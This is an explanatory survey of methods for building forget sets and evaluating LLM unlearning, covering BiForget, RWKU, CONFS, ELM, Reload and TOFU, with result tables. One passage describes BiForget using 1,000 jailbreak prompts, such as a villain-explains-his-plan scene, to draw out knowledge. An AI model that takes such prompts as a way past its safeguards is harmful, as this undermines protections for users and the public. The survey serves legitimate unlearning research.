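BiForget begins by asking the target model for a handful of points about the domain, such as "the Philosopher's Stone, the Elder Wand, and the Horcruxes". In the first stage, templates turn each point into requests, for instance to explain its significance in two or three sentences. The model answers at four temperatures, which control how random its word choices are, and BiForget keeps the answers that a classifier assigns to the domain.

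BiForget decides when to stop by converting the n texts written so far into embeddings, vectors h₁ to hₙ that represent their meaning, and computing the average distance between pairs:

$$\mathrm{Dist}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(h_i,h_j)\big)$$

The first stage ends when this average changes by less than 0.001 between two checks.

The second stage is meant to find knowledge that plain requests may miss. BiForget sends the model 1,000 jailbreak prompts, including a scene in which a villain explains his plan to a captured hero. It also has the model write 1,000 question-answer pairs about the domain and keeps those the model seems to have memorised. It judges this from the 20% of tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability, because a memorised text should contain few improbable tokens.

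When the request is to unlearn particular statements, there is no need to search for topics. BiForget prompts the model to rephrase each statement from a different perspective or in a different style, and trains on the originals together with the rephrasings. One round of rephrasing is usually enough because the meaning varies so little.

When the average distance between texts converges, new texts are about as varied as the old ones, but the set may still not cover the domain. Suppose the model writes equally often about three topics, and the distance is 0 between texts on the same topic and 1 between texts on different topics. The average distance settles near 0.67 whether the domain contains three topics or three hundred.

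### Relevance and diversity as measures of a forget set

Xu and colleagues assess a finished set by relevance, diversity and size. For relevance, they embed 1,000 texts, take the 200 closest to the domain's name, and measure how far the centre of this group lies from the name on a two-dimensional map. For diversity, they use remote-clique, a score based on the distances between embeddings. They measure size as the number of 128-token chunks.

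| Forget set | Distance from the name (lower is better) | Diversity | Chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter: novels | 36.4 | 0.528 | 8,401 |
| Harry Potter: textbook | 48.1 | 0.532 | 20,806 |
| Harry Potter: BiForget | 14.9 | 0.582 | 4,122 |
| Biosecurity: experts | 44.4 | 0.137 | 24,453 |
| Biosecurity: textbook | 29.7 | 0.153 | 20,505 |
| Biosecurity: filtered | 37.0 | 0.337 | 26,105 |
| Biosecurity: BiForget | 19.9 | 0.363 | 9,196 |
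| Cybersecurity: experts | 9.0 | 0.169 | 1,000 |
| Cybersecurity: textbook | 63.4 | 0.161 | 20,893 |
| Cybersecurity: filtered | 57.1 | 0.271 | 92,737 |
| Cybersecurity: BiForget | 49.4 | 0.324 | 9,403 |

BiForget's sets are the most diverse in every domain and, except in cybersecurity, the closest to the domain's name. But text that repeats a name scores as closer to it. BiForget's templates contain the domain's name, and its printed answers often do too, whereas a page of a novel can be entirely about Harry Potter without resembling the phrase "Harry Potter". The closeness measure also uses only the closest fifth of the sample, so a large amount of irrelevant text may not affect it.

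Zhu and colleagues tested relevance more directly by showing pairs of texts to two language models and asking which text was closer to the domain. The models usually picked the textbook, but for cybersecurity one of them picked both the experts' texts and the keyword facts over the textbook.

Neither measure is a good predictor of unlearning performance. The experts' biosecurity set is the least diverse of the four biosecurity sets above and the farthest from the domain's name, yet it had the best average utility in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. The filtered set is more than twice as diverse as the textbook but had a lower average utility.

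Diversity can also guide how a forget set is generated. *Reveal and Release* (Xie, Teng and colleagues, 2025) searches for prompts that get the target model to write relevant, diverse text. It measures diversity with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct texts in a set. A hundred copies of one text score 1, and a hundred texts with nothing in common score 100. It combines this with a relevance score in a weighted harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

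### How well BiForget's data unlearns

Xu and colleagues tested their sets on Llama-3-8B with RMU, ELM and OBLIVIATE, an earlier method from members of the same group. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on biosecurity, cybersecurity and MMLU.

| Method | Experts | Textbook | BiForget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 71.1 / 47.2 / 63.8 | 71.1 / 47.2 / 63.8 | 71.1 / 47.2 / 63.8 |
| RMU | 28.4 / 26.3 / 59.1 | 33.0 / 27.2 / 45.0 | 26.5 / 28.6 / 62.7 |
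| ELM | 32.2 / 27.1 / 61.6 | 60.2 / 45.3 / 60.1 | 29.3 / 33.9 / 57.3 |
| OBLIVIATE | 32.1 / 25.7 / 61.7 | 59.2 / 28.0 / 57.5 | 24.4 / 26.5 / 61.0 |

With all three methods, BiForget produced the most forgetting of biosecurity, but the experts' data did better for cybersecurity. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker knowledge of cybersecurity, which limits what it can write. A model may also recognise the right answer to a question without being able to state the fact on its own, and a forget set written by the model would then omit that fact.

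Xu and colleagues' results disagree with those of Zhu and colleagues on the same model, even though Xu and colleagues took their settings from that study. With ELM on biosecurity, Zhu and colleagues found that the textbook worked better than the experts' data, leaving accuracy at 45.0% rather than 56.7%. Xu and colleagues found the reverse, with accuracy at 60.2% for the textbook and 32.2% for the experts' data. Differences between two groups' runs can be as large as the differences between forget sets, so a lead of a few points means little until another group reproduces it.

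On the Harry Potter model, the same penalised gradient ascent left a retained-knowledge score of 20.7 with BiForget's data, compared with 12.0 with the novels, but even the higher score is less than a third of the original. Xu and colleagues also report that removing the jailbreak and memorisation prompts made it easier to detect that the model had trained on the books. They tested this with plain gradient ascent, which had already reduced the model's retained knowledge to zero, so the result gives weak support for the second stage.

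Rephrasing gave mostly small gains on TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors. Its forget quality score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely an unlearned model resembles a retrained one. When the target was 1% of the authors, the score rose from 0.27 to 0.33 with NPO and from 0.01 to 0.14 with gradient ascent. With OBLIVIATE it rose from 0.08 to 0.92, but by only 0.01 when the target was 10% of the authors. The rephrased sets contain at least twice as many examples as the originals, so extra training may account for some of these gains.

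### An outside writer or the target model

Xu and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for the target model. Let g_f be the average gradient over the true forget data, whose distribution is p_f, and let g(q) be the average gradient over synthetic data with distribution q. If similar texts have similar gradients, then

$$\lVert g(q)-g_f\rVert \le L\,W_1(q,p_f)$$

W₁ measures how far the texts in q would have to move to become p_f, and L limits how fast the gradient can change from one text to another. The limit on the error is therefore tighter for data closer to the true forget data. The mathematics doesn't settle whether the target model's writing is closer than an outside model's, which is the point in dispute. The argument assumes that it is, because the target model trained on the true data.

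Their experiment compares text about Harry Potter generated by three models. The target model's text was at a distance of 14.9 from the domain's name, compared with 18.0 for Llama 3's and 19.7 for Qwen2.5-14B's. But the target model had an unusual advantage because it had been fine-tuned on the novels. The comparison also measured only relevance and did not test how well each model's text worked for unlearning.

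Zhu and colleagues did run that test, using their outline with RR.

| Unlearned model and domain | Written by GPT-4o-mini | Written by Mistral | Written by Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, biosecurity | 21.5 | 29.0 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3, biosecurity | 21.4 | 18.1 | 12.7 |
| Mistral, Harry Potter | 32.6 | 32.4 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3, Harry Potter | 33.4 | 34.1 | 34.0 |

Llama 3's biosecurity text was the least effective for both models, including Llama 3 itself. The quality of the writing therefore seems to have mattered more than whether the writer matched the target model. Llama 3's text was perhaps worse because its safety training makes it write vaguely about biosecurity. For Harry Potter, the choice of writer made almost no difference.

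Xie and colleagues provide better evidence for using the target model as the data source, because they compared sources at nearly equal levels of forgetting. They made Llama-3-8B worse at picking out people's names in a text and checked whether it could still find organisations, concepts, places and dates. The average score on these other categories fell from 0.46 to 0.23 with existing labelled data, and to 0.28 with labels the model had produced. They found the same advantage when unlearning toxic language. Both targets are skills or habits, so the result may not carry over to knowledge of a domain.

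An outside model can cover a domain more broadly. GPT-4o-mini's outline has 800 points, whereas BiForget's default is six points per round. But a stronger outside model will also write facts that the target model never learned, and training the target to forget those can damage it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, taught a model some facts about fictitious authors and withheld others. They then used gradient ascent on either the known facts alone or both sets together. After 60 steps, the known targets had fallen to similar probabilities, 0.31 and 0.29. But the average probability of answers that the model should have kept was 0.66 after training on the known facts alone and 0.41 after training on both sets. The difference was much smaller when they scored the model's written answers by word overlap, at 0.64 and 0.61.

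The target model can also write things it doesn't know by inventing them. In one of BiForget's printed Harry Potter samples, Harry negotiates a contract with Dr. Al, the villain from the jailbreak prompt. In a biosecurity sample, Dr. Al laughs maniacally about taking over the world. Such text may do little harm in a forget set for a whole domain, where much of the forgetting seems to come from the vocabulary, but it adds no facts for the model to unlearn.

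Kim and colleagues filter out invented answers by asking the target model each question five times and dropping the answers it contradicts. In their test, this cut a set that the model had written itself from 757 question-answer pairs to 300. The share of pairs that matched facts the model had been taught rose from 23% to 43%, and the set still covered about 38% of those facts. A developer could apply the same check to an outside writer's textbook, which would keep its breadth and remove much of what the target model never learned. But it would also remove facts that the model can recognise but not recall, which a multiple-choice test would still detect.

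## Targets given only as a name or description

In *data-blind unlearning*, a developer has the trained model and a name or description of the target, but neither the training data nor a forget set. Ruth's letter, for example, gives her name and some facts but no documents. Textbooks written by GPT-4o-mini supply the missing examples for a broad domain, but an outside writer can't do the same for a private person. Ruth can list facts about herself, but she can't see which of them the model learned.

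### The RWKU benchmark

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this setting. An unlearning method receives only the model and a target such as "Stephen King", usually with a short description to distinguish the target from namesakes. The benchmark provides no retain data. It also omits the forget data, because handling private text again could cause another leak and because a fact may come from more documents than anyone could find. The targets are 200 famous people, chosen by Wikipedia page views.

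The benchmark tests forgetting with 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 questions and 6,984 adversarial prompts. The adversarial prompts come in nine types, including asking in another language, offering multiple choices, and describing the person and asking for the name. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the tests from Wikipedia passages and kept those that Llama-3-8B answered correctly. Another 11,379 tests cover neighbouring knowledge, drawn from the links on each person's Wikipedia page. After unlearning Stephen King, a model should fail to identify the author of *The Shining* but still identify the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

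Jin and colleagues produced a forget set by having the original model write descriptions of the person to be forgotten. They compared unlearning on this text with unlearning on the person's Wikipedia page, using gradient ascent on one person at a time. The table gives scores out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, averaged over 100 people.

| Model | Forget data | Target | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
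| Llama-3-8B | None | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Wikipedia | 41.4 | 68.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Model's own text | 41.9 | 79.0 |
| Phi-3 Mini | None | 51.8 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Wikipedia | 42.2 | 54.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Model's own text | 21.6 | 50.2 |

On Llama, unlearning with the model's own text caused as much forgetting as unlearning with Wikipedia text, with about half the damage to neighbouring knowledge. On Phi-3, the model's own text caused much more forgetting than Wikipedia text and slightly more damage. Jin and colleagues suggest that a Wikipedia page contains a lot of irrelevant material, while the model's own text is closer to what it has memorized.

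Unlearning with the model's own text did less well on a test of text prediction. Jin and colleagues measured the model's prediction error on fragments of text about each target, since a low error can show that a model has trained on a text. Llama's error rose only from 227 to 259 after unlearning with its own text, compared with 1,641 after unlearning with Wikipedia. But unlearning with Wikipedia also raised the error on unrelated fragments from 230 to 766, so much of its apparent advantage comes from general damage to the model.

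Famous people are an easy case for this approach because a model can write a lot of true text about someone like Stephen King. If a person's name appeared in only a few training documents, most of what the model writes about them may be invented.

### A concept as the facts that contain its name

*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* gives the name-only request a formal meaning. It defines a concept as the set U of all knowledge triplets in the model that have the target's name as subject or object. For Ruth, U would include (Ruth, employer, St Anne's) and (Tom, mother, Ruth). Let M(x) be the model's answer to a prompt x, let x ⊕ M(x) be the prompt and answer joined together, and let g be a function that extracts the triplets stated in a text. The requirement is that, for every prompt x and every triplet k in U,

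$$k\notin g(x)\;\Rightarrow\; k\notin g\big(x\oplus M(x)\big)$$

If a user asks "Where does Ruth work?" and the model answers "St Anne's", the answer breaks the rule because the question and answer together state the triplet, which the question alone does not. If Ruth pastes in a CV that names her employer, the model is allowed to repeat the name. The definition therefore permits the model to use facts in the prompt, an ability that Peng and colleagues found unlearning often damages.

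Nobody can check every prompt, so the paper uses two narrower tests. In *node unlearning*, the model must not produce the target's name when given facts about the target. In *edge unlearning*, it must not produce those facts when given the name.

The method alternates between two kinds of forget text, both written by the target model. At the start, the original model writes explanations in answer to "Tell me about Ruth", and training lowers the probability of the whole text. In every pass, the current, partly unlearned model also lists triplets about the target, and the original model rejects those it considers invalid. The method turns each remaining triplet into a sentence and splits it after the name:

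$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}}=\log p_\theta(\text{“works at St Anne's”}\mid\text{“Ruth”})$$

Minimising this loss makes the model less likely to produce the fact after the name, without training it against the name itself. The model writes new triplets in every pass, so the forget set is updated to cover what the model can still produce.

The researchers tested the method on 30 real people and on invented authors from the TOFU dataset, whom they had first taught the models about. They compared it with gradient ascent on external text, using Wikipedia for the real people and the TOFU text for the invented authors. In all the runs below, the score on the target fell to zero on both tests. Each cell shows the percentage of names, then of attributes, that the model still got right for other people, counting only questions it had answered correctly before unlearning.

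| People and model | Supplied text | Model's own triplets and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Real, Mistral-7B | 9.3 / 12.4 | 69.8 / 84.0 |
| Real, Llama-3.1-8B | 11.6 / 20.6 | 49.3 / 70.3 |
| Invented, Mistral-7B | 38.9 / 67.9 | 72.2 / 69.4 |
| Invented, Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7 / 4.1 | 55.6 / 61.1 |

The method does far less damage than gradient ascent on supplied text, but the damage is still large. After forgetting one real person, Llama could no longer name the subject in half of the tests on other people. Those people were chosen at random, so the experiment doesn't show how much Llama forgot about the target's relatives or colleagues. The zeros also depend on the stopping rule, because the researchers checked the test scores every five passes and reported the first point at which both reached zero. A company with only Ruth's name would have no such test for deciding when to stop.

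On Mistral, training on triplets alone left scores of 80.1% on tests for the target's name and 23.9% on tests for attributes. Training on explanations alone reduced both scores to zero, but also cut the scores for other people to 17.0% and 33.1%. Adding triplets to the explanations lets training stop earlier, which probably explains much of the improvement from using both.

The triplets covered only 38% of the facts that Mistral knew about the targets in the test data. When the researchers prompted for each relation on a prepared list, such as birthplace or occupation, coverage rose to 88%. Forgetting was complete with both sets, but the larger set did less harm in these tests. Llama's score for other people's attributes, for example, rose from 70.3% to 85.7%. Prompting this way requires knowing which relations to ask about.

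The order in which triplets appear might indicate when to stop training. In a case study on Jesus Christ, the model first listed central facts such as the birthplace and the crucifixion, then moved towards peripheral ones. This shift could mean that further training will do more harm than good, although the researchers didn't test it as a stopping rule.

### Skills, themes and facts without the name

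The definition works best for people because many facts about a person include their name. It works less well for a domain such as biosecurity. "Anthrax is a bacterial disease" belongs to that domain, but neither its subject nor its object is "biosecurity". A set of triplets containing "biosecurity" would include little of what a biologist knows.

Even when the target is a person, a fact can identify them without naming them, as in the earlier example of the county chess champion who works at St Anne's. That triplet contains the hospital and the chess title but not Ruth, so it is outside U. *From Anchors to Supervision* goes somewhat beyond the target's direct facts. It prompts the model for statements about the target, then for statements about how each neighbouring entity relates to the target. It combines pairs of neighbours into single statements and turns these into questions. But every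 question must include the target's name, so this forget set would also omit the chess clue.

The paper on concept unlearning explicitly excludes procedural knowledge, such as how to make a bomb. A procedure depends on the order of its steps and on what to do when one fails, and separate facts about a named thing don't capture either. Themes and style raise a similar problem. A triplet can state that Harry Potter's story deals with death, but removing that triplet wouldn't stop a model from writing a new story in the novels' style.

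### When the request doesn't match the model's knowledge

Kim and colleagues use the term *forget-set misalignment* for a mismatch between the forget set and what the model has learned. The forget set may omit facts the model knows, or include facts it never learned. To study the two errors separately, they took 20 of TOFU's invented authors as targets and divided 15 questions about each into three equal groups:

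| Group | Did the model learn the facts? | Did the request include them? |
|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | Yes | Yes |
| Known but omitted | Yes | No |
| Requested but never learned | No | Yes |

The model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, also learned all the facts about the other 180 authors, which it was supposed to keep.

Their analysis starts from one step of gradient ascent. Let g_F be the gradient of the average loss on the forget set F, and η the size of the step. The parameters change from θ to θ + ηg_F. To a first approximation, the loss on any other set D then changes by

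$$\Delta \mathcal{L}(D)\approx \eta\,\langle g_F,\,g_D\rangle$$

The inner product ⟨g_F, g_D⟩ is large and positive if the step that makes the model worse on F also makes it worse on D. If it is near zero, D hardly changes. Kim and colleagues use this to ask whether unlearning some facts about an author spreads to the others. They subtract the change on the retained authors, so that general damage doesn't count as forgetting:

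$$E=\Delta\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{omitted}})-\Delta\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{retained}})\approx \eta\big(\langle g_F,g_{\text{omitted}}\rangle-\langle g_F,g_{\text{retained}}\rangle\big)$$

E stayed near zero throughout training, while the same quantity rose sharply for the requested facts. The probabilities of the correct answers followed the same pattern when the forget set contained only the known and requested facts.

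| Step | Known and requested | Known but omitted | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| 24 | 0.650 | 0.901 | 0.888 |
| 60 | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |

The model assigned lower probability to the omitted facts, but the probability of facts about other authors fell at almost the same rate. If Ruth's forget set lists her employer and omits her illness, this result suggests that the model will forget her illness only as it gets worse at recalling similar facts about other people.

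Adding facts the model had never learned caused a different problem. As the previous section described, it made correct answers about the other authors much less likely and produced hardly any extra forgetting. Kim and colleagues explain this by dividing the damage between the two parts of the forget set. With equal numbers of known (K) and never-learned (N) facts,

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{retained}})\approx \tfrac{\eta}{2}\langle g_K,g_{\text{retained}}\rangle+\tfrac{\eta}{2}\langle g_N,g_{\text{retained}}\rangle$$

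They found that the second term was much larger. In their explanation, the gradient on a known fact concentrates on what the model stores about that author. The model has stored nothing about a fact it never learned, so the gradient on that fact overlaps with the model's general ability to answer such questions.

The size of the gradients probably matters too. For a single token with probability p, the derivative of log p with respect to the model's score for that token is 1 − p. This is 0.005 for a fact the model gives a probability of 0.995, and 0.95 for a fact it gives a probability of 0.05. The inner product of two gradients depends on their lengths as well as their directions, so its size alone can't show how much of the damage comes from overlap.

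Guessing what to include is risky because, in these tests, a broad request damaged other knowledge and a narrow one left facts in place. The tests used gradient ascent with no retain loss, however, and adding one should limit the damage from a broad request.

### How CONFS builds a forget set

Kim and colleagues address this problem with CONFS (confession-to-forget-set), which starts from a name and uses the model's own answers to decide what belongs in the forget set.

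1. *Confession.* The target model receives the name and a request to recall everything it can, without speculating. CONFS repeats the prompt five times to get different facts.
2. *Structuring.* GPT-4o converts each claim into triplets and splits any that contain several facts. "Ruth is a nurse at St Anne's" becomes one triplet for her occupation and another for her employer.
3. *Reconfession.* If the object of a triplet may have further details, GPT-4o picks one and the target model supplies it or answers "unknown". A book that an author wrote might lead to its year of publication.
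4. *Question writing.* GPT-4o writes one question for each simple triplet and two for each triplet with an added detail.
5. *Consistency check.* This is the repeated questioning described in the previous section. A smaller language model estimates how likely each of the five new answers is to contradict the recorded one, and CONFS keeps the pair if the average is below 0.7.

GPT-4o only reorganises the answers and is not supposed to add facts. Smaller open models did this nearly as well. For each author, building the forget set took about four minutes on one GPU, and unlearning took about ten more.

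Reconfession finds facts that the first prompt misses, but it can also extend the target. If Ruth's job at St Anne's led to a question about where the hospital is, the forget set would include the hospital's location, which the model should keep.

The 300 pairs in CONFS's set covered 38% of the 400 original pairs, compared with 18% for 392 pairs written by free recall and 16% for 4,000 pairs written by RWKU's procedure. The 38% may understate CONFS's coverage, because one original answer often combines several facts that CONFS separates. Kim and colleagues report that more than half of the missed answers have at least one component in the CONFS set. However, some of their examples are loose matches, such as pairing the original fact that Behrouz Rohani was born in Tehran with a CONFS question about where he lives.

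The next table compares the sets after unlearning 20 authors with three update methods. Each cell gives the average probability of the correct answers for the forgotten authors, then for the retained ones. Both were about 0.99 before unlearning.

| Forget set | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent with retain loss | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 0.303 / 0.331 | 0.448 / 0.843 | 0.318 / 0.353 |
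| Free recall | 0.540 / 0.527 | 0.716 / 0.759 | 0.562 / 0.454 |
| RWKU's procedure | 0.385 / 0.368 | 0.633 / 0.768 | 0.634 / 0.580 |
| CONFS | 0.372 / 0.621 | 0.521 / 0.781 | 0.443 / 0.681 |

Of the sets built without the original data, only CONFS clearly separated forgotten from retained authors with all three methods. With gradient ascent and NPO, it separated them better than the original pairs did. Misalignment can't explain that result, since the original pairs exactly match what the model learned. CONFS's short questions about single attributes may have helped, or its smaller size may have caused less general damage.

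On real people, CONFS had little advantage. With gradient ascent, the score on direct questions about the first ten people in RWKU fell from 0.521 to 0.060 using CONFS and to 0.065 using the benchmark's own forget set. With NPO, both sets gave 0.080. The difference was clear only with refusal tuning, where the score was 0.368 for CONFS and 0.525 for the benchmark's set, but CONFS also lowered the score on neighbouring questions from 0.529 to 0.488. Ordinary text may be good enough for a famous person because most of what the model writes is something it already knows.

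### Stable but false answers

The consistency check keeps a false answer, such as that Ruth works at St Mary's, if the model gives it consistently. Kim and colleagues include such answers deliberately, because the model will still give them to users and because no one can trace an answer to its source without the training data. They define a fact as memorised if the model produces it when prompted and repeats it consistently, whether or not any document contains it.

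This definition suits a person who cares what strangers hear about them. A false claim can harm Ruth as much as a true one, and a forget set limited to true facts would leave the false claim in the model. The definition fits the retraining standard less well, because a retrained model might still give the false answer if it comes from a general pattern, such as most nurses in her town working at St Mary's. Training against the answer could then weaken a pattern that is useful for other questions.

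Kim and colleagues counted 54% of the facts in the CONFS set as outside the original data, compared with 68% for RWKU's procedure and 91% for free recall. Damage to retained knowledge rose in the same order. The 54% may include false answers the model gives confidently, answers it contradicts, and true facts that the strict matching missed. Kim and colleagues didn't measure the effect of stable false answers separately.

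The check is also lenient about what counts as stable. If three of the five new answers flatly contradict the recorded one and the other two agree, the average contradiction score is 0.6 and the pair stays. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would remove such a pair, but in the TOFU test doing so raised the share of matching facts only from 43% to 46%.

The concept-unlearning experiments offer some indirect evidence that false facts in a forget set don't always make unlearning worse. GPT-4 judged 69% of Mistral's triplets and 55% of Llama's to be correct. Using GPT-4o to reject false triplets raised both figures to about 96%. After this filtering, Llama kept more of other people's attributes (83.1%, up from 70.3%), but Mistral kept fewer (78.9%, down from 84.0%).

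### ELM: a description that selects what to suppress

In ELM, the developer supplies the concept as a pair of descriptions. One, c₋, introduces a text as the work of an expert on the subject, and the other, c₊, as the work of a novice who knows nothing about it. Gandikota and colleagues use these descriptions to turn the language model into a classifier. By Bayes' rule, if an expert introduction makes a text much more likely than a novice introduction does, the text probably shows expert knowledge. ELM applies this test to each next token x_t, given the preceding tokens x_{<t}:

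$$P_{\text{erased}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;\propto\; P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P(x_t\mid c_+,x_{<t})}{P(x_t\mid c_-,x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

P is the original model and η sets the strength of the change. Suppose the text is "Harry goes to school at" and only two continuations are possible, "Hogwarts" and "home". The original model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. These become 0.9 and 0.1 with the expert description, and 0.3 and 0.7 with the novice description. With η = 1, the products are 0.8 × 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.27 and 0.2 × 0.7/0.1 = 1.4. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives "Hogwarts" a probability of 0.16. ELM trains the model to reproduce these new probabilities.

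The calculation requires text. Gandikota and colleagues used 3,000 excerpts from the novels for the Harry Potter target, 5,000 texts for biosecurity and 1,000 for cybersecurity, each up to 700 characters long. They also used retain documents, on which the model learns to match its original predictions. Without these, the Zephyr-7B model's MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 23.6%, about the level of guessing.

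The descriptions affect what the model forgets. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced the novice–expert probabilities with random ones, accuracy on the biosecurity questions was 57.9%, versus 29.7% with the full method. On the Harry Potter questions, ELM lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 66.4% to 38.3%, while its MMLU score fell from 47.0% to 45.3%. ELM also weakened knowledge of closely related subjects, which the two descriptions do little to protect.

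A developer could combine ELM with text that a model writes from the name alone, as Xu and colleagues did with BiForget. ELM uses a description in the forget loss, but the developer still has to find or generate the forget set.

### Reload: unlearning after deleting the forget data

A company that uses Ruth's documents for unlearning has to keep them until it has finished. Companies often process deletion requests in batches, so this could take months, and a data breach during that time could expose her. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes Reload, which lets the company delete the documents immediately.

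Their method for ordinary classifiers relies on the fact that a total loss is the sum of the losses on individual examples. At the end of training, the company stores the gradient of the loss on the full dataset D. When a request arrives, it deletes the forget data and computes the gradient on the remaining data D_r. Subtraction then gives the gradient on the deleted examples D_f:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(D_f)=\nabla\mathcal{L}(D)-\nabla\mathcal{L}(D_r)$$

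Reload takes a single step of gradient ascent in this direction, because the stored gradient applies only to the original parameters. It then uses the gradients to identify the weights most closely tied to the deleted data, resets them, and trains the model on the retain set until it recovers. Newatia and colleagues call this *partially-blind unlearning* because the method uses the retain set and information saved from training.

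For a fully trained model, the stored gradient may contain little information. Training is meant to bring the total gradient to zero. If it succeeds, the gradient on the deleted data is the negative of the gradient on the retain set, so the ascent step is the same as an ordinary training step on the retain set. The company could then compute that step without a stored gradient.

Reload worked well on images. After it unlearned a random 10% of the training images in CIFAR-100, a standard image dataset, the model's accuracy on those images was within 0.3 percentage points of a retrained model's. The gap was 13 points for SalUn, which used the deleted images.

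Large language models have too much training data for this procedure, so Newatia and colleagues use a version that stores no gradient. The developer supplies prompts about the target, such as "Who is Harry Potter?", and a small sample of retain data. The target model answers the prompts, and an outside model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, turns each answer into a new prompt meant to draw out more knowledge. Reload then takes its ascent step on the target model's new answers, which are effectively a synthetic forget set. If Ruth were the target, the procedure would send whatever the model had revealed about her to the company that runs the outside model.

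On TOFU, this version made the model forget two authors. Its forget quality score was 0.40, where a score well above 0.05 means the test could not distinguish the model from a retrained one. General performance improved slightly. With 10 or 20 authors, the model forgot the targets but didn't recover its other abilities. Newatia and colleagues suspect the retain sample was too small, since it had at most 195 examples, while ten authors have 200 questions.

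### What "data-free" means

The word "data-free" could describe most of these methods, but each still needs something besides the model.

| Method | How the developer states the target | Text or gradient used for forgetting | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU's baseline | Name and short description | Text by the target model | Nothing further for gradient ascent |
| Concept unlearning | Name | Triplets and explanations by the target model | A test to decide when to stop |
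| CONFS | Name | Questions and answers based on the target model's claims | A model to structure the claims, one to check consistency, and retain data for some update methods |
| ELM | Expert and novice descriptions | Documents on the subject | Retain documents |
| Reload for classifiers | The examples to delete | Difference between two gradients | The retain set and a gradient saved from training |
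| Reload for language models | Prompts about the target | Answers by the target model | A retain sample and an outside model |

A language-model unlearning method is accurately called "data-free" if nobody has to supply a forget set. RWKU's baseline, concept unlearning, CONFS and the language-model version of Reload meet this condition, but they all generate text about the target and train against it. ELM requires a supplied forget set. Reload for classifiers comes closest to unlearning without forget examples, although someone must still identify those examples to delete them.

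Evaluating any of these methods still requires data. The RWKU tests come from Wikipedia, and the TOFU tests come from the facts researchers taught the model. The company could ask Ruth for a list of true facts to turn into test questions, but that would mean collecting more personal data about her. The list would also omit any false claims the model makes about her.

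## Invented facts and pretrained knowledge as test targets

Researchers can't check whether a model has forgotten everything about a real person unless they know what it had learned, so many of them use invented people instead. They write facts that appear nowhere in the pretraining data, fine-tune the model on them, and then apply unlearning to some of them. Facts taught this way are *injected knowledge*, while *pretrained knowledge* is what the model learned from its original corpus. Ruth's request is about pretrained knowledge, so results on invented people help her only if both kinds of knowledge respond similarly to unlearning.

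### The TOFU benchmark

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. In a first attempt, GPT-4 gave most authors a birth year in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "shadows". Maini and colleagues then specified attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations in the prompt to keep these patterns out of the data. Five passes of fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's word-overlap score on the questions from 0.36 to 0.98. The task is to unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the fictitious authors and keep the rest.

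Because the authors are invented, the forget set is complete: the researchers wrote every text from which the model learned about them. A retrained reference is also cheap, since it takes only a second fine-tuning run on the authors to be kept. With a reference available, Maini and colleagues could test statistically whether an unlearned model resembles it. For each question q, they compute a truth ratio:

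$$R(q)=\frac{\text{average of } P(a'\mid q)^{1/|a'|} \text{ over five wrong answers } a'}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here ã is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and the exponents adjust for length. One question is which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. If the model gives "historical fiction" a length-adjusted probability of 0.6 and wrong answers such as "romance" an average of 0.2, the ratio is 0.33. A model never trained on text about her might give both 0.3, for a ratio of 1.

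A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the reference. It finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions and converts it into a p-value, which is TOFU's forget quality score. The test is less sensitive for small forget sets. To distinguish the models at p < 0.05, it needs a gap of more than about 0.30 with two authors and 40 questions, but only about 0.10 with 20 authors and 400 questions.

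Even so, none of the four methods Maini and colleagues tried passed the test when the forget set covered two authors. With more authors, some runs passed, but those models had become unusable. A model that outputs gibberish can pass because it assigns about equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers, as the reference model does. TOFU therefore pairs forget quality with a utility score, which combines results on the other invented authors, real authors and general facts. Cho, Hwang and colleagues point out in *Reference-specific unlearning metrics can hide the truth* that forget quality also depends heavily on which reference answers the researchers choose.

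*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models, and *ICCU* (2026) still uses it. But it leaves out much of what makes a real unlearning request hard. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that TOFU supplies the forget set, which a company would first have to find, and that it covers only facts learned in fine-tuning. They say the second limitation is deliberate, because it is hard to measure how much text about a real person a model was pretrained on. *PULSE* (2025), which tests models that handle both images and text, warns that pretrained knowledge may be much harder or easier to unlearn than facts learned in fine-tuning.

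### Comparing injected and pretrained knowledge

In an early comparison, *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2024) unlearned 20 invented authors from TOFU and 20 real celebrities from Llama-2-7B, one at a time, using 20 question-answer pairs for each. The paper concluded that injected knowledge is more fragile than pretrained knowledge, but its evidence concerns people who were not targets. When the target was an invented author, three of the five update methods damaged the model's knowledge of other invented authors more than its knowledge of real authors and general facts. When the target was a celebrity, the model's knowledge of other celebrities fell about as much as its other knowledge.

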